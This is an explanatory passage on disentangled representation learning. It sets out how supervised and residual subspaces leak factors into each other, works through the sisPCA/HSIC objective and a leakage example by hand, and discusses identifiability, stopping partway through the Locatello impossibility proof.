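# Separating labelled from unlabelled factors in one representation: what can be identified and what leaks

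## What does it mean to learn labelled and unlabelled factors in one model?

Representation learning is machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation or code, that keeps the useful information. In most models, no single number in the code has a specific meaning. Disentangled representation learning tries to make each part of the code change with one property of the data and stay the same when other properties change. A property that varies between examples is called a factor of variation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, give the example of Shape3D, a test set of simple scenes with six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle.

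Real data do not come with a complete list of factors. In *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021) point out that age, gender and hair colour are far from enough to determine what a face looks like, and that nobody could list all the attributes needed. In practice, people label the few factors they care about and leave the rest unlabelled.

If a collection of car photographs is labelled only by car type, then car type is a labelled factor and viewpoint, the angle of the camera relative to the car, is an unlabelled one. An encoder maps each photograph $x$ to a code with two parts, $s$ and $r$, and a decoder maps the two parts back to a photograph. Training ties $s$, the supervised subspace, to the car-type label. The residual subspace $r$ gets no label and is meant to hold the viewpoint and whatever else varies. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent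 Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) studies nearly this case, but with a weaker label that indicates only that two images show the same car, not which car it is.

### Two building blocks

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to get a code. It finds the direction along which the data spread out most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, the first direction is the unit vector $u$ that maximises $u^\top \Sigma u$, which is the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue. The code is an example's position along the first few directions. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) explains that these directions also give the smallest reconstruction error, so PCA is already an encoder with a decoder. A linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its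 input through a narrow middle layer using only linear steps, ends up with the same subspace. PCA selects directions by their variance, regardless of what they mean. If turning the camera changes more pixels than changing the car does, the first entries of the code describe viewpoint.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) swaps the linear maps for neural networks and the single code for a probability distribution. For each image the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the model draws a code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this way of sampling a reparameterisation; it lets training adjust the encoder by ordinary gradient descent. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

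$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \le \log p(x).$$

The expectation term rewards good reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z\mid x)$ lies from a prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, so it penalizes the information that the code carries about the image. Wang and colleagues report that increasing this penalty tends to give more disentangled codes but worse reconstructions.

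### The split objective

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write most of representation learning as a task loss plus a weighted constraint on the code. A model with a supervised and a residual subspace has two tasks and at most one or two constraints. With $(s, r)$ for the encoder's output, $h$ for a small predictor and $d$ for the decoder, it minimises, on average over the data,

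$$L_{\text{label}}\big(h(s),\,y\big) \;+\; \alpha\, L_{\text{rec}}\big(d(s,r),\,x\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D(s,r).$$

The label fit $L_{\text{label}}$ measures how well $h$ predicts the car type $y$ from $s$, but it doesn't limit what else $s$ contains. The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how well the photograph, including its viewpoint, can be reconstructed from $s$ and $r$ together. It is the same whether the viewpoint is stored in $s$ or $r$. The optional independence penalty $D$ penalizes any information that $s$ carries about $r$ across the dataset. Even together, the three terms don't guarantee that the labelled and unlabelled factors are separated. If $s$ has enough dimensions to store the whole image and $r$ is constant, the label fit and the reconstruction can be perfect and the dependence is exactly zero.

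Models differ most in the constraint. *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (Su, Knowles and Rabadan, 2024) builds a linear version with several subspaces and penalises a kernel measure of dependence between them. With a linear kernel, the penalty removes only linear correlation, so a value of zero does not guarantee independence, as Su and colleagues note. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a classifier to predict the label from what the residual code $r$ can reconstruct, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail. This penalises dependence between $r$ and the label, not between $r$ and $s$.

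### The early semi-supervised autoencoders

The split goes back at least to *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014), which aimed to classify images from few labels. In the model called M2, a class $y$ and a continuous variable $z$, independent under the prior, jointly generate an image. For handwritten digits, $y$ is the digit and $z$ is the handwriting style. When an image has a label, the objective is the VAE bound with $y$ filled in. When it has none, the bound averages over all classes, using the probabilities from the encoder's classifier $q(y\mid x)$. Because the classifier appeared only in the unlabelled part, it learned nothing from the labelled images. Kingma and colleagues therefore added the term $-\log q(y\mid x)$ on labelled images, with a weight of 0.1 times the number of data points. This term is the label fit of the generic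 objective, and $\log p(x\mid y,z)$ is the reconstruction. The objective has no explicit independence penalty and relies on the prior instead.

With labels for 100 digits out of a training set of 50,000, M2 misclassified about 12% of test digits, against about 26% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Stacking M2 on features from an ordinary VAE reduced the error to 3.3%. The evidence for separation was visual. When Kingma and colleagues fixed the class and varied $z$, the digits went from upright to slanted. They also inferred $z$ from a test image and varied the class, which produced all ten digits in what looks like the same handwriting. These pictures are striking, but they don't measure how much information $z$ contains about $y$. The error rates don't either, since they measure only how well the model predicts $y$.

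*Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (Siddharth, Paige and colleagues, 2017) generalised this approach. The modeller names some interpretable variables, discrete or continuous, with any pattern of dependence among them, and supplies labels for a fraction of the data. Neural networks learn the remaining variables "in an entangled manner". The objective adds a second weight that sets how much the labelled examples count relative to the unlabelled ones. On digits, the results match M2's. On photographs of 38 people, a supervised version of the model, trained with labels for identity and light direction, could change either while holding its other variables fixed. For a semi-supervised version, with labels on only six images per person, the paper reports error rates for predicting identity and light direction.

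In M2 the supervised part is just the class, one of ten values, so it can carry almost no information about handwriting. A vector of several continuous numbers, or even a set of soft class probabilities, can carry more. To keep soft probabilities from carrying information about other attributes, Gabbay and colleagues penalise undecided predictions on unlabelled images, which keeps the classifier's output close to a choice of one class.

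### Leakage in two directions

Leakage into the supervised subspace means that $s$ encodes an unlabelled factor, or that changing $s$ changes one. For example, photographs of the same car from the front and from the side might get different type codes, or changing the type code might rotate the car as well as change its type. Su and colleagues warn that in their linear model, unknown attributes that belong in the residual subspace can turn up in the supervised subspaces.

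Leakage into the residual subspace means that $r$ depends on a labelled factor. Here, the viewpoint code would contain information about the car type. Slavutsky and colleagues attribute leakage to the objective of the conditional VAE, in which the encoder and decoder both receive the label. The objective does not force the residual code to exclude label information, and they add that keeping it there improves reconstruction. That claim seems a little strong for an ideal decoder, which already has the label, and the KL term penalizes storing the information twice. But the penalty does not rule out leakage, and real decoders, which are not ideal, may still benefit from the duplicate information.

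The word "depends" is ambiguous when factors are correlated. If photographers mostly shoot sports cars from the front, even a perfect viewpoint code will partly predict car type. The useful test is to change the car while keeping the viewpoint fixed, and check whether $r$ changes.

### What a code contains and what it controls

That test concerns the encoder. Someone who edits images cares about the decoder, and the two can disagree. Szabó and colleagues state the requirements separately. Let $f(v,c)$ be the process that renders car $c$ from viewpoint $v$. On the encoder side, each code must be an invertible function of its own factor and must not vary with the other. On the decoder side, take the viewpoint code from a photograph $x_1 = f(v_1,c_1)$ and the type code from $x_2 = f(v_2,c_2)$. The result must be the second car from the first angle:

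$$d\big(s(x_2),\, r(x_1)\big) = f(v_1, c_2).$$

If the encoder puts the viewpoint in both codes but the decoder reads it only from $r$, swapping type codes works perfectly even though $s$ leaks the viewpoint. Swapping can also fail when $s$ holds only the type. If the decoder renders the same viewpoint code as "facing left" for one car and "facing right" for another, swapping type codes turns the car round. Szabó and colleagues prove that their same-car labels cannot rule this out.

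Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split the decoder requirement into two properties. A code is consistent with its factor if the factor stays fixed whenever the code does, however the other codes vary. It is restrictive if changing it changes only its own factor. To define this exactly they imagine an oracle $e^*$ that reads the true factors off any image. The type code is restrictive when

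$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_{v}(d(s,r)) - e^*_{v}(d(s',r)) \big\rVert^2 = 0,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are two independent draws given the same $r$, and $e^*_v$ is the oracle's reading of the viewpoint. Because the draws are conditional on $r$, the definition still works when the factors are correlated. A code can have either property without the other. With only two codes, a restrictive type code is the same thing as a consistent viewpoint code, since both say that the viewpoint survives any change of $s$. There are matching definitions for the encoder, and it is those that Shu and colleagues measure in their experiments, because with synthetic data the true image-making process is available and can stand in for the oracle.

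### Identifiability and inductive bias

Suppose somebody adds two numbers and reports only the sum, 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, and hearing the sum again won't show which. If we also assume that the two numbers are equal, they must be 5 and 5.

The addends are not identifiable from the sum. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the strict definition that a model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observations are the same setting. This is a property of the model, not the fitting method, so a better optimiser can't make an unidentifiable model identifiable. In classical factor analysis, the data are a linear mixture $x = Bz + \varepsilon$ of standard Gaussian factors $z$ plus noise. For any rotation $P$, the mixture $BP$ with factors $P^\top z$ gives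 the same distribution, because rotating a standard Gaussian doesn't change its distribution. The VAE's usual prior has the same symmetry.

The assumption that the addends are equal is an inductive bias, something that favours one solution among those that fit equally well. It makes the answer unique, but the answer is still wrong if the numbers were really 3 and 7. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that disentanglement without any labels is impossible unless there are biases on both the model and the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that both are needed because the model's bias picks out particular solutions, which are the true ones only if the data has the assumed structure.

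The strict definition is usually too demanding to be useful. It doesn't matter whether the viewpoint code is in degrees or radians, so researchers ask for identifiability up to harmless changes. Li and colleagues distinguish two levels. Component-wise identifiability recovers each factor separately, up to reordering and an invertible rescaling of each one. Block-identifiability recovers a group of factors as a whole, up to an invertible change within the group, with nothing from outside it. The block version is normally the realistic target for a residual subspace. If the camera can move both sideways and up, $r$ may mix the two angles, provided that both can be recovered from it and it contains nothing about the type of car.

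### Why the separation matters

In editing, a failure to separate the factors is visible, because someone who asks for another car gets another angle too. Explanation is harder because the failure may not be visible at all. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, stress that two generative models can assign identical probabilities to all data while working quite differently inside. Anyone who explains a prediction by pointing to the "car type" part of a code is making a claim about how the model works inside, and good predictions and realistic images don't support that claim. Moran and Aragam see two solutions, restricting the form of the model or collecting richer data from different environments.

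Scientists often want the code more than the predictions. Su and colleagues analyse the activity of 8,203 genes in liver cells from mice with malaria. The cells differ in time since infection, technical batch and quality. They give time its own subspace so that they can look separately for changes that infection causes regardless of time point. Because their model is linear, they can read off which genes contribute to those changes and treat them as candidates for the genes behind the liver's lasting defence. If time or batch effects have leaked into the part of the code that holds the infection signal, some genes will be candidates only because of when the cells were collected or how the laboratory handled them.

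## Why does a supervised subspace absorb attributes that nobody labelled?

When an unlabelled attribute ends up in a supervised subspace of a deep network, it is hard to tell whether the objective, the architecture or the optimiser is responsible. The linear model that Su and colleagues fitted to the malaria data, supervised independent subspace PCA (sisPCA), is easier to study because every entry of its code is a weighted sum of the original measurements. We can therefore work out on paper which sums score best under the objective.

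### Measuring dependence

sisPCA uses the same measure to tie a subspace to its label and to keep subspaces apart. This is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed as a general test of whether two variables are related. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two examples. For $n$ examples, let the matrix $K$ hold the similarity of every pair according to their codes, and let $L$ hold the similarity of every pair according to their labels. The estimate from data is

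$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. The trace then sums the product of the two similarities over every pair of examples, so HSIC is large when examples with similar codes also tend to have similar labels.

The kernel determines which kinds of dependence HSIC detects. With a linear kernel, which measures similarity by the dot product, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between the entries of the code and the entries of the label. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. For categories such as cancer type, Su and colleagues use a kernel that equals 1 for two examples of the same category and 0 otherwise.

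### The sisPCA objective

Let $X$ be the data, with one row per example and each column centred on zero. Subspace $j$ has a matrix $U_j$ of perpendicular unit directions, and its code is $Z_j = XU_j$. Su and colleagues choose the directions that maximise

$$\sum_j \mathrm{tr}(K_{Z_j} H K_{Y_j} H)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{tr}(K_{Z_i} H K_{Z_j} H), \qquad U_j^\top U_j = I.$$

The first sum measures how strongly each subspace depends on its own label $Y_j$, and the second is the independence penalty. If $\lambda = 0$, the subspaces don't interact, and each one is the solution to supervised PCA, which Barshan, Ghodsi and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2010). With linear kernels on the codes, its exact solution is the leading eigenvectors of $X^\top H K_Y H X$. When $\lambda$ is positive, the algorithm cycles through the subspaces. At each step it subtracts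 a multiple of the other subspaces' kernels from the label kernel and solves the eigenvector problem again.

The residual subspace has no label, so Su and colleagues use the identity matrix in place of $K_Y$, which treats each example as similar only to itself. Barshan and colleagues had already shown that this turns supervised PCA into ordinary PCA, because $X^\top H I H X$ is the covariance matrix of the data up to a constant. sisPCA therefore finds the residual subspace by PCA with a penalty for overlapping the supervised subspaces. It has no separate reconstruction term because PCA already minimises the reconstruction error: for perpendicular unit directions $U$, $\lVert X - XUU^\top\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 - \lVert XU\rVert^2$.

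### Two pulls on each supervised direction

Consider one supervised direction $u$ and one numerical label $y$, with linear kernels. The label term is $(y^\top X u)^2$, which is the squared covariance between the score $Xu$ and the label, times a constant. Flipping the sign of $u$ changes nothing that matters, so we can maximise $y^\top Xu$ instead. In an appendix, Su and colleagues rewrite this as a regression problem. Expanding the square gives

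$$\lVert y - Xu\rVert^2 - \lVert Xu\rVert^2 = \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,y^\top X u,$$

and $\lVert y\rVert^2$ is a constant, so the best $u$ is the one that minimises the left-hand side. Using the identity from PCA to replace $-\lVert Xu\rVert^2$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \lVert y - Xu\rVert^2 + \lVert X - Xuu^\top\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error of a regression that predicts the label from the score. The second is the PCA reconstruction error, which doesn't involve the label. Su and colleagues conclude that two forces shape each supervised subspace, one aligning it with its target and the other making it capture major variation in the data. They attribute leakage into these subspaces to the second force.

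This is right, but the objective does not reward unlabelled variation in itself. The phrase "two forces" could suggest that it does. The regression error contains a $+\lVert Xu\rVert^2$ term, which makes ordinary regression avoid irrelevant variation. The extra term in supervised PCA cancels it exactly, so supervised PCA does not penalize irrelevant variation that comes along with the label.

For a label of fixed variance, the squared covariance that supervised PCA maximises is proportional to the squared correlation times the variance of the score. *Representing complex data using localized principal components with application to astronomical data* (2007) contrasts least squares, which maximises the correlation and ignores the variance, with partial least squares, which maximises the product. Partial least squares is an older regression method that has the same first direction as supervised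 PCA when there is a single numerical label. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as a search for directions with both high variance and high correlation with the response. A direction with enough variance can therefore be chosen even if its correlation with the label is mediocre.

Su and colleagues also give a Bayesian version. Let $\sigma_i^2$ measure the variance of the data along the $i$-th principal direction, in decreasing order, and let $k_i$ be the component of $u$ along it. Up to a constant, maximising the covariance means minimising $\lVert y - Xu\rVert^2 + \sum_i (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_i^2)k_i^2$. This is a regression with a prior that shrinks the weights most in the directions where the data vary least. If the clean signal for the label lies in such a direction, the prior shrinks the weight on that signal.

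### A leak worked out by hand

Suppose there are two measurements and two hidden factors. The labelled factor $s$ and the unlabelled factor $t$ are independent and have variance 1, and the data are

$$x = a_1 s + a_2 t, \qquad a_1 = (1,\,0), \quad a_2 = (1.8,\,2.4), \qquad y = s.$$

The first measurement is $s + 1.8t$ and the second is $2.4t$. This is close to the easiest version of the problem, because there is no noise and the label is the factor itself.

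For a unit direction $u = (u_1, u_2)$, the covariance of the score with the label is $u_1$. This is largest at $u = (1, 0)$, where the covariance is 1 and the score is $s + 1.8t$. The variance of that score is $1 + 3.24 = 4.24$, of which 76% comes from the unlabelled factor $t$. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives a score of $0.8s + (1.44 - 1.44)t = 0.8s$, which contains no $t$, but its squared covariance with the label is only 0.64. The criterion, squared covariance, is the squared correlation multiplied by the variance of the score. The first direction has a squared correlation of 0.24 and a variance of 4.24, which multiply to about 1, while the second has a squared correlation of 1 and a variance of 0.64.

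In general, the covariance criterion picks the direction of $a_1$, and the amount of $t$ in the score is $a_1\cdot a_2 / \lVert a_1\rVert$. So $t$ leaks only if its effects on the measurements overlap with those of the labelled factor, meaning that $a_1\cdot a_2$ is not zero, and the leak then grows in proportion to the size of $t$. If $a_2$ were $(0, 3)$, $t$ would have the same total variance as before, but none of it would leak. I would expect overlap to be normal in gene data, where one gene can respond to infection, time and stress.

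Ordinary regression recovers $s$ exactly in this example. It gives the first measurement a weight of 1 and the second a weight of $-0.75$, so the score is $s + 1.8t - 0.75 \times 2.4t = s$. The second measurement contains no information about the label on its own, but regression uses it to subtract the contamination from the first. If each measurement has independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, regression lets a little of $t$ through, because cancelling it completely would amplify the noise. The ratio of $t$ to $s$ in the score is then $1.8\tau^2/(5.76+\tau^2)$, or about 0.03 when $\tau^2 = 0.1$.

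Chemists using partial least squares encountered the same kind of unwanted variation. Trygg and Wold (2002), in *Orthogonal projections to latent structures (O-PLS)*, address it by removing systematic variation in the data that is uncorrelated with the label. In the example, that variation is the second measurement, $2.4t$. Once it is removed from both measurements, the direction with the largest covariance gives exactly $s$.

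### Adding a residual direction

A residual subspace might fix the leak, because it could encode $t$ instead. To test this, we add a residual direction $v$ whose score must be uncorrelated with the score of the supervised direction $u$, as a strong linear penalty would require. We then rate each pair of directions by $w$ times the squared covariance between $u$'s score and the label, plus the variance of $v$'s score, where $w$ is the weight on the label.

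| Pair | Supervised score | Residual score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $0.8s$ | $2.4t$ | $0.64w + 5.76$ |
| Principal axes | $0.77s - 0.16t$ | $0.64s + 3.00t$ | $0.587w + 9.386$ |
| Covariance direction and its partner | $s + 1.8t$ | $0.71s - 0.40t$ | $w + 0.667$ |

The clean pair beats the principal axes only if $w$ is above about 68 and beats the covariance direction only if $w$ is below about 14, so it doesn't beat both at any label weight.

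The size of the leak depends on the label weight $w$. With a small $w$, the best pair is close to the principal axes, and only about 4% of the variance of each score comes from the wrong factor. With a large $w$, the best pair approaches the covariance direction, and the wrong factor accounts for 76% of the variance of each score, even though the two scores remain uncorrelated. Increasing $w$ therefore makes the leak much worse here, although it seems like the natural way to fix a contaminated supervised subspace. With the sisPCA kernels exactly as written, $w$ equals the number of examples $n$, because the label term grows with $n^2$ and the variance term with $n$.

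How much of $t$ the supervised subspace absorbs also depends on whether $t$ has its own label. If it does, we can replace the residual variance with the squared covariance between $v$'s score and $t$, weighted equally with the covariance for $s$. In the best pair, only about 4% of the variance in the supervised score for $s$ then comes from $t$. The penalty works much better between two supervised subspaces than between a supervised one and a residual one, because the second label exerts as strong a pull as the first.

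The objective causes the leak in this example, since the data and labels determine $s$ and regression finds it. Other objectives could find it too. For example, *H-SPLID* (2025) penalises dependence between the input and the label subspace, which counteracts the tendency to capture variance. Other leaks can occur under any objective because the labels do not determine a unique answer.

### The simulated test of the residual subspace

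Su and colleagues test the residual subspace on data whose hidden structure is known. Six hidden coordinates form three two-dimensional subspaces, S1, S2 and S3. The points form two Gaussian clusters in S1, fill a square with some noise in S2, and form a ring in S3. A random matrix mixes the six coordinates into 20 measurements. The model receives the cluster labels for S1 and the noise-free positions for S2, but nothing about the ring, which the residual subspace should recover.

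The sispca tutorial *Recovering supervised and unsupervised subspaces in simulated data* contains the code, which draws 2,000 points and divides each hidden coordinate by its variance. Dividing by the standard deviation would have given every coordinate a variance of 1, but dividing by the variance gives the largest variance to the coordinates that started with the smallest. By my calculation, the S2 coordinates end up with a variance of about 10.7, compared with 1.9 for the ring and 0.5 for the clusters.

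Without the penalty, all three subspaces mainly show the square (S2), including the one that has the cluster labels. The tutorial notes that supervised PCA "cannot recover 'S1' even under supervision". The worked example predicts this result because the entries of the mixing matrix lie between 0 and 1, so all six coordinates push the measurements in broadly similar directions, and S2 is large. Su and colleagues report similar results with a Gaussian matrix, where the overlaps are smaller and random.

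With linear kernels and $\lambda = 1$, the factors separate much better. Each of the first two subspaces shows its own label, and the ring appears in the residual subspace. But the second axis of the residual subspace also contains some information about the clusters, so a labelled factor leaks into the residual.

I think this test is easier than it looks. S2, the factor that causes the trouble, has a label, so its own subspace can capture it and the penalty can remove it from S1. The only unlabelled factor, the ring, has about a sixth of the variance of S2. The worked example is harder because nobody labelled its dominant factor. The evidence consists of scatter plots, so there is no measure of how much of the ring remains in the supervised subspaces.

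The rank of the label kernel limits leakage in sisPCA. Su and colleagues explain that a supervised subspace has roughly as many usable dimensions as that rank, which is one for a single numerical label and about $k$ for $k$ categories. Any extra axes are close to zero. In the plots, the S1 code runs from about $-2$ to 2 along its first axis and only from about $-0.025$ to 0.025 along its second. This limit stops a supervised subspace from storing the whole dataset, but unlabelled attributes can still enter the usable dimensions, as in the worked example, where a single number was 76% unlabelled.

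### When the Gaussian kernel makes things worse

In the simulation, a Gaussian kernel separated the subspaces less well than a linear penalty, although in principle it should do better because a linear penalty removes only linear correlation. With the Gaussian kernel and $\lambda = 30$, Su and colleagues recovered S1 and S2 only partially, and traces of the square remained in S1. The residual subspace collapsed to one dimension and so lost the ring.

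They read the collapse as a partial illustration of the identifiability problem, and suggest that it may be worse with Gaussian kernels because the HSIC values are smaller and tie the subspaces to their labels more weakly. But the optimiser could also be responsible. The Gaussian version has no exact solution for each step, so it relies on gradient descent, which Su and colleagues say isn't guaranteed to converge and often meets local optima. In the sispca tutorial, a run with $\lambda = 1$ stopped at its limit of 20 passes while the loss was still moving up and down. The penalty may also contribute. The data occupy only 6 of the 20 dimensions, so a direction can point into the empty ones, where its score is constant and incurs no penalty because a constant is independent of everything. I wouldn't put much weight on the experiment as evidence about identifiability, because it can't show whether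 the collapse is a property of the optimum or a result of failing to reach it.

### Tests on biological data

Each test on the real datasets uses two supervised subspaces and no residual subspace. Su and colleagues mostly measure separation with the silhouette score, which runs from $-1$ to 1 and is high when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

The breast cancer experiment comes closest to testing for an attribute that nobody labelled. The data contain 30 features of cell nuclei from images of 569 breast masses. Su and colleagues used the mean and spread of the nuclear radius to supervise one subspace, the mean and spread of nuclear symmetry to supervise the other, and the remaining 26 features as input. They used the diagnosis, malignant or benign, only for evaluation. Without the penalty, the symmetry subspace separated the diagnoses with a silhouette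 score of 0.408. The two symmetry features alone score only 0.092, so most of that diagnostic information seems to have come from elsewhere, presumably from the size of the nuclei. With the penalty at $\lambda = 10$, the symmetry subspace's score fell to 0.034, while the radius subspace's score rose from 0.470 to 0.516.

The attribute leaked, and the penalty removed it. But the radius features helped, because they predict the diagnosis well, with a score of 0.457, and had their own subspace. The final score of 0.034 is also lower than the symmetry features' 0.092, so the penalty may have removed some diagnostic information that symmetry does carry.

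The second dataset covers DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change with age and in cancer. It includes 5,000 sites on the genome in 9,725 tumour samples of 33 cancer types. One subspace is labelled with the patient's age and the other with the cancer type.

| Measure | PCA | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with age, age subspace | 0.213 | 0.278 | 0.286 | 0.294 |
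| Correlation with age, cancer subspace | 0.213 | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
| Silhouette for cancer type, age subspace | 0.074 | −0.183 | −0.221 | −0.230 |
| Silhouette for cancer type, cancer subspace | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| Linear HSIC between subspaces | 481.6 | 189.7 | 0.0002 | 0.000024 |
| Gaussian HSIC between subspaces | 0.011 | 0.0065 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

Each correlation is a rank correlation, reported for the subspace axis where it is strongest. The penalty more than halves the correlation between the cancer subspace and age, while preserving almost all of the cancer information. Most of the benefit is already present at $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 reduces the linear penalty by nearly another factor of ten, but the Gaussian HSIC doesn't change, and the correlation with age rises slightly.

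Some of what remains may not be leakage, since different cancers may tend to occur at different ages. Su and colleagues explain that stronger penalties don't always produce better codes, partly because ageing is linked to tumour formation, so removing age also removes information about cancer type. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which correlated labels make the problem fundamentally different from the one with independent labels.

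Su and colleagues also report the Grassmann distance, which combines the angles between two subspaces. For methylation, it rises from 3.09 without the penalty to 4.97 with it. The second value is the maximum for ten-dimensional subspaces, $\sqrt{10}\,\pi/2$, which would normally indicate perfect separation. I trust the correlations more, because the age subspace has only one usable dimension and the other nine axes are mostly numerical error.

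The malaria data cover 19,053 liver cells from five time points and from uninfected control mice, with labels for whether each cell harbours the parasite and when it was collected. The models use the 2,000 most variable genes. Ordinary PCA separates the cells mostly by time, with a silhouette score of 0.311 for time point and $-0.014$ for infection. In the infection subspace, the infection score is 0.207 for supervised PCA, 0.235 for sisPCA, and $-0.015$ for a VAE with label predictors and a Gaussian HSIC penalty. In the time subspace, that VAE separates the time points better than sisPCA, scoring 0.582 against 0.355. When Su and colleagues changed the VAE to model raw gene counts, its infection score rose to 0.233.

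The sisPCA paper reports that the infection subspace of supervised PCA still contains strong time effects, and that sisPCA effectively eliminates them. The plots may support this, but the silhouette scores don't. The score for time point in the infection subspace is $-0.029$ without the penalty and $-0.028$ with it. The paper also reports that the penalty mainly affects the second axis of the infection subspace, and that the genes with the most weight on the first axis are similar for all values of $\lambda$, including zero. This supports the biological interpretation, since the list of genes doesn't depend on a tuning choice, but it also makes the list weak evidence that the penalty is useful.

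The methylation and malaria tests both measure whether one labelled factor has leaked into the subspace of another, which is the case where the second label helps. They provide little evidence about unlabelled factors. Technical batch had no subspace in the malaria analysis, and it could be in the infection subspace without changing any of these scores. The tables also have no error bars. Su and colleagues argue that none are needed because PCA and supervised PCA are deterministic, but a different sample of patients or mice would still give different numbers, and gaps as small as 0.106 against 0.107 are not meaningful.

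### The limit that Su and colleagues state

Su and colleagues' model relies on labels to tell the subspaces apart, which is its main weakness. They warn of identifiability issues "if the supervisions are too similar, or when one subspace is unsupervised".

They illustrate the problem of similar labels with data that vary along only one axis and two labels that differ only by a factor $c$. In simplified form, the model maximises $u + cv - \lambda uv$, where $u$ and $v$, both between 0 and 1, measure how much each subspace uses the axis. Both subspaces use it when $\lambda$ is small, but when $\lambda$ is large, only the subspace for the label with the larger scale does. If $c = 1$, the two solutions are equally good. The units of a label can therefore determine which subspace gets the signal.

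The unsupervised case covers two different problems. In the worked example, the best pair is wrong, even though it is unique for almost every $w$, apart from signs. Because it is unique, this isn't strictly a failure of identifiability, and a better objective solves it. Su and colleagues also consider the case where every subspace has the identity as its target kernel. Swapping any two subspaces of the same dimension then leaves the objective unchanged, so more data of the same kind can't determine which is which.

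## Why can unlabelled data alone not separate the factors?

Swapping two unlabelled subspaces does little harm, because each one still holds the same factors. A worse problem is that a model can mix several factors into every part of its code and still produce exactly the same distribution of data. This matters most for the residual subspace, because no label determines where each factor goes within it.

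### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose that photographs of a single car vary in two ways, the height of the camera, $z_1$, and the brightness of the light, $z_2$. The two factors are independent, each follows a standard Gaussian, and a decoder $G$ turns every pair of values into a photograph. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

$$\tilde z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \tilde z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

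Each new variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. This also follows from the density, which is proportional to $\exp(-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2)$. It depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change that distance.

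But neither new variable is height or brightness. If the camera goes up by one unit while the light stays the same, both new variables increase by 0.71.

A second decoder can take $\tilde z$ as its input, undo the rotation and then apply $G$. It produces the same photographs with the same probabilities, so no one could tell which decoder made them, even with an unlimited supply of photographs. Reconstruction is equally good with either code. An independence penalty doesn't help, because the coordinates of the rotated code are independent too.

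### Extending the rotation to other distributions

The trick seems to work only with Gaussian factors. If both factors were uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would produce a diamond. The coordinates of a point in the diamond are not independent, because when one is at its extreme, the other has only one possible value.

Locatello and colleagues prove that non-Gaussian factors have the same problem. Their Theorem 1 concerns two or more independent factors with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

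$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

at almost every point $u$. In other words, each new variable changes whenever any one of the original factors changes.

The proof avoids the diamond by making the factors Gaussian before it rotates them:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $F_i(z_i)$, where $F_i$ is the factor's cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
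2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, to each percentile. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each one now depends on all the factors.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, using $\Phi$ and $F_i^{-1}$. Each variable gets back the distribution of the original factor.

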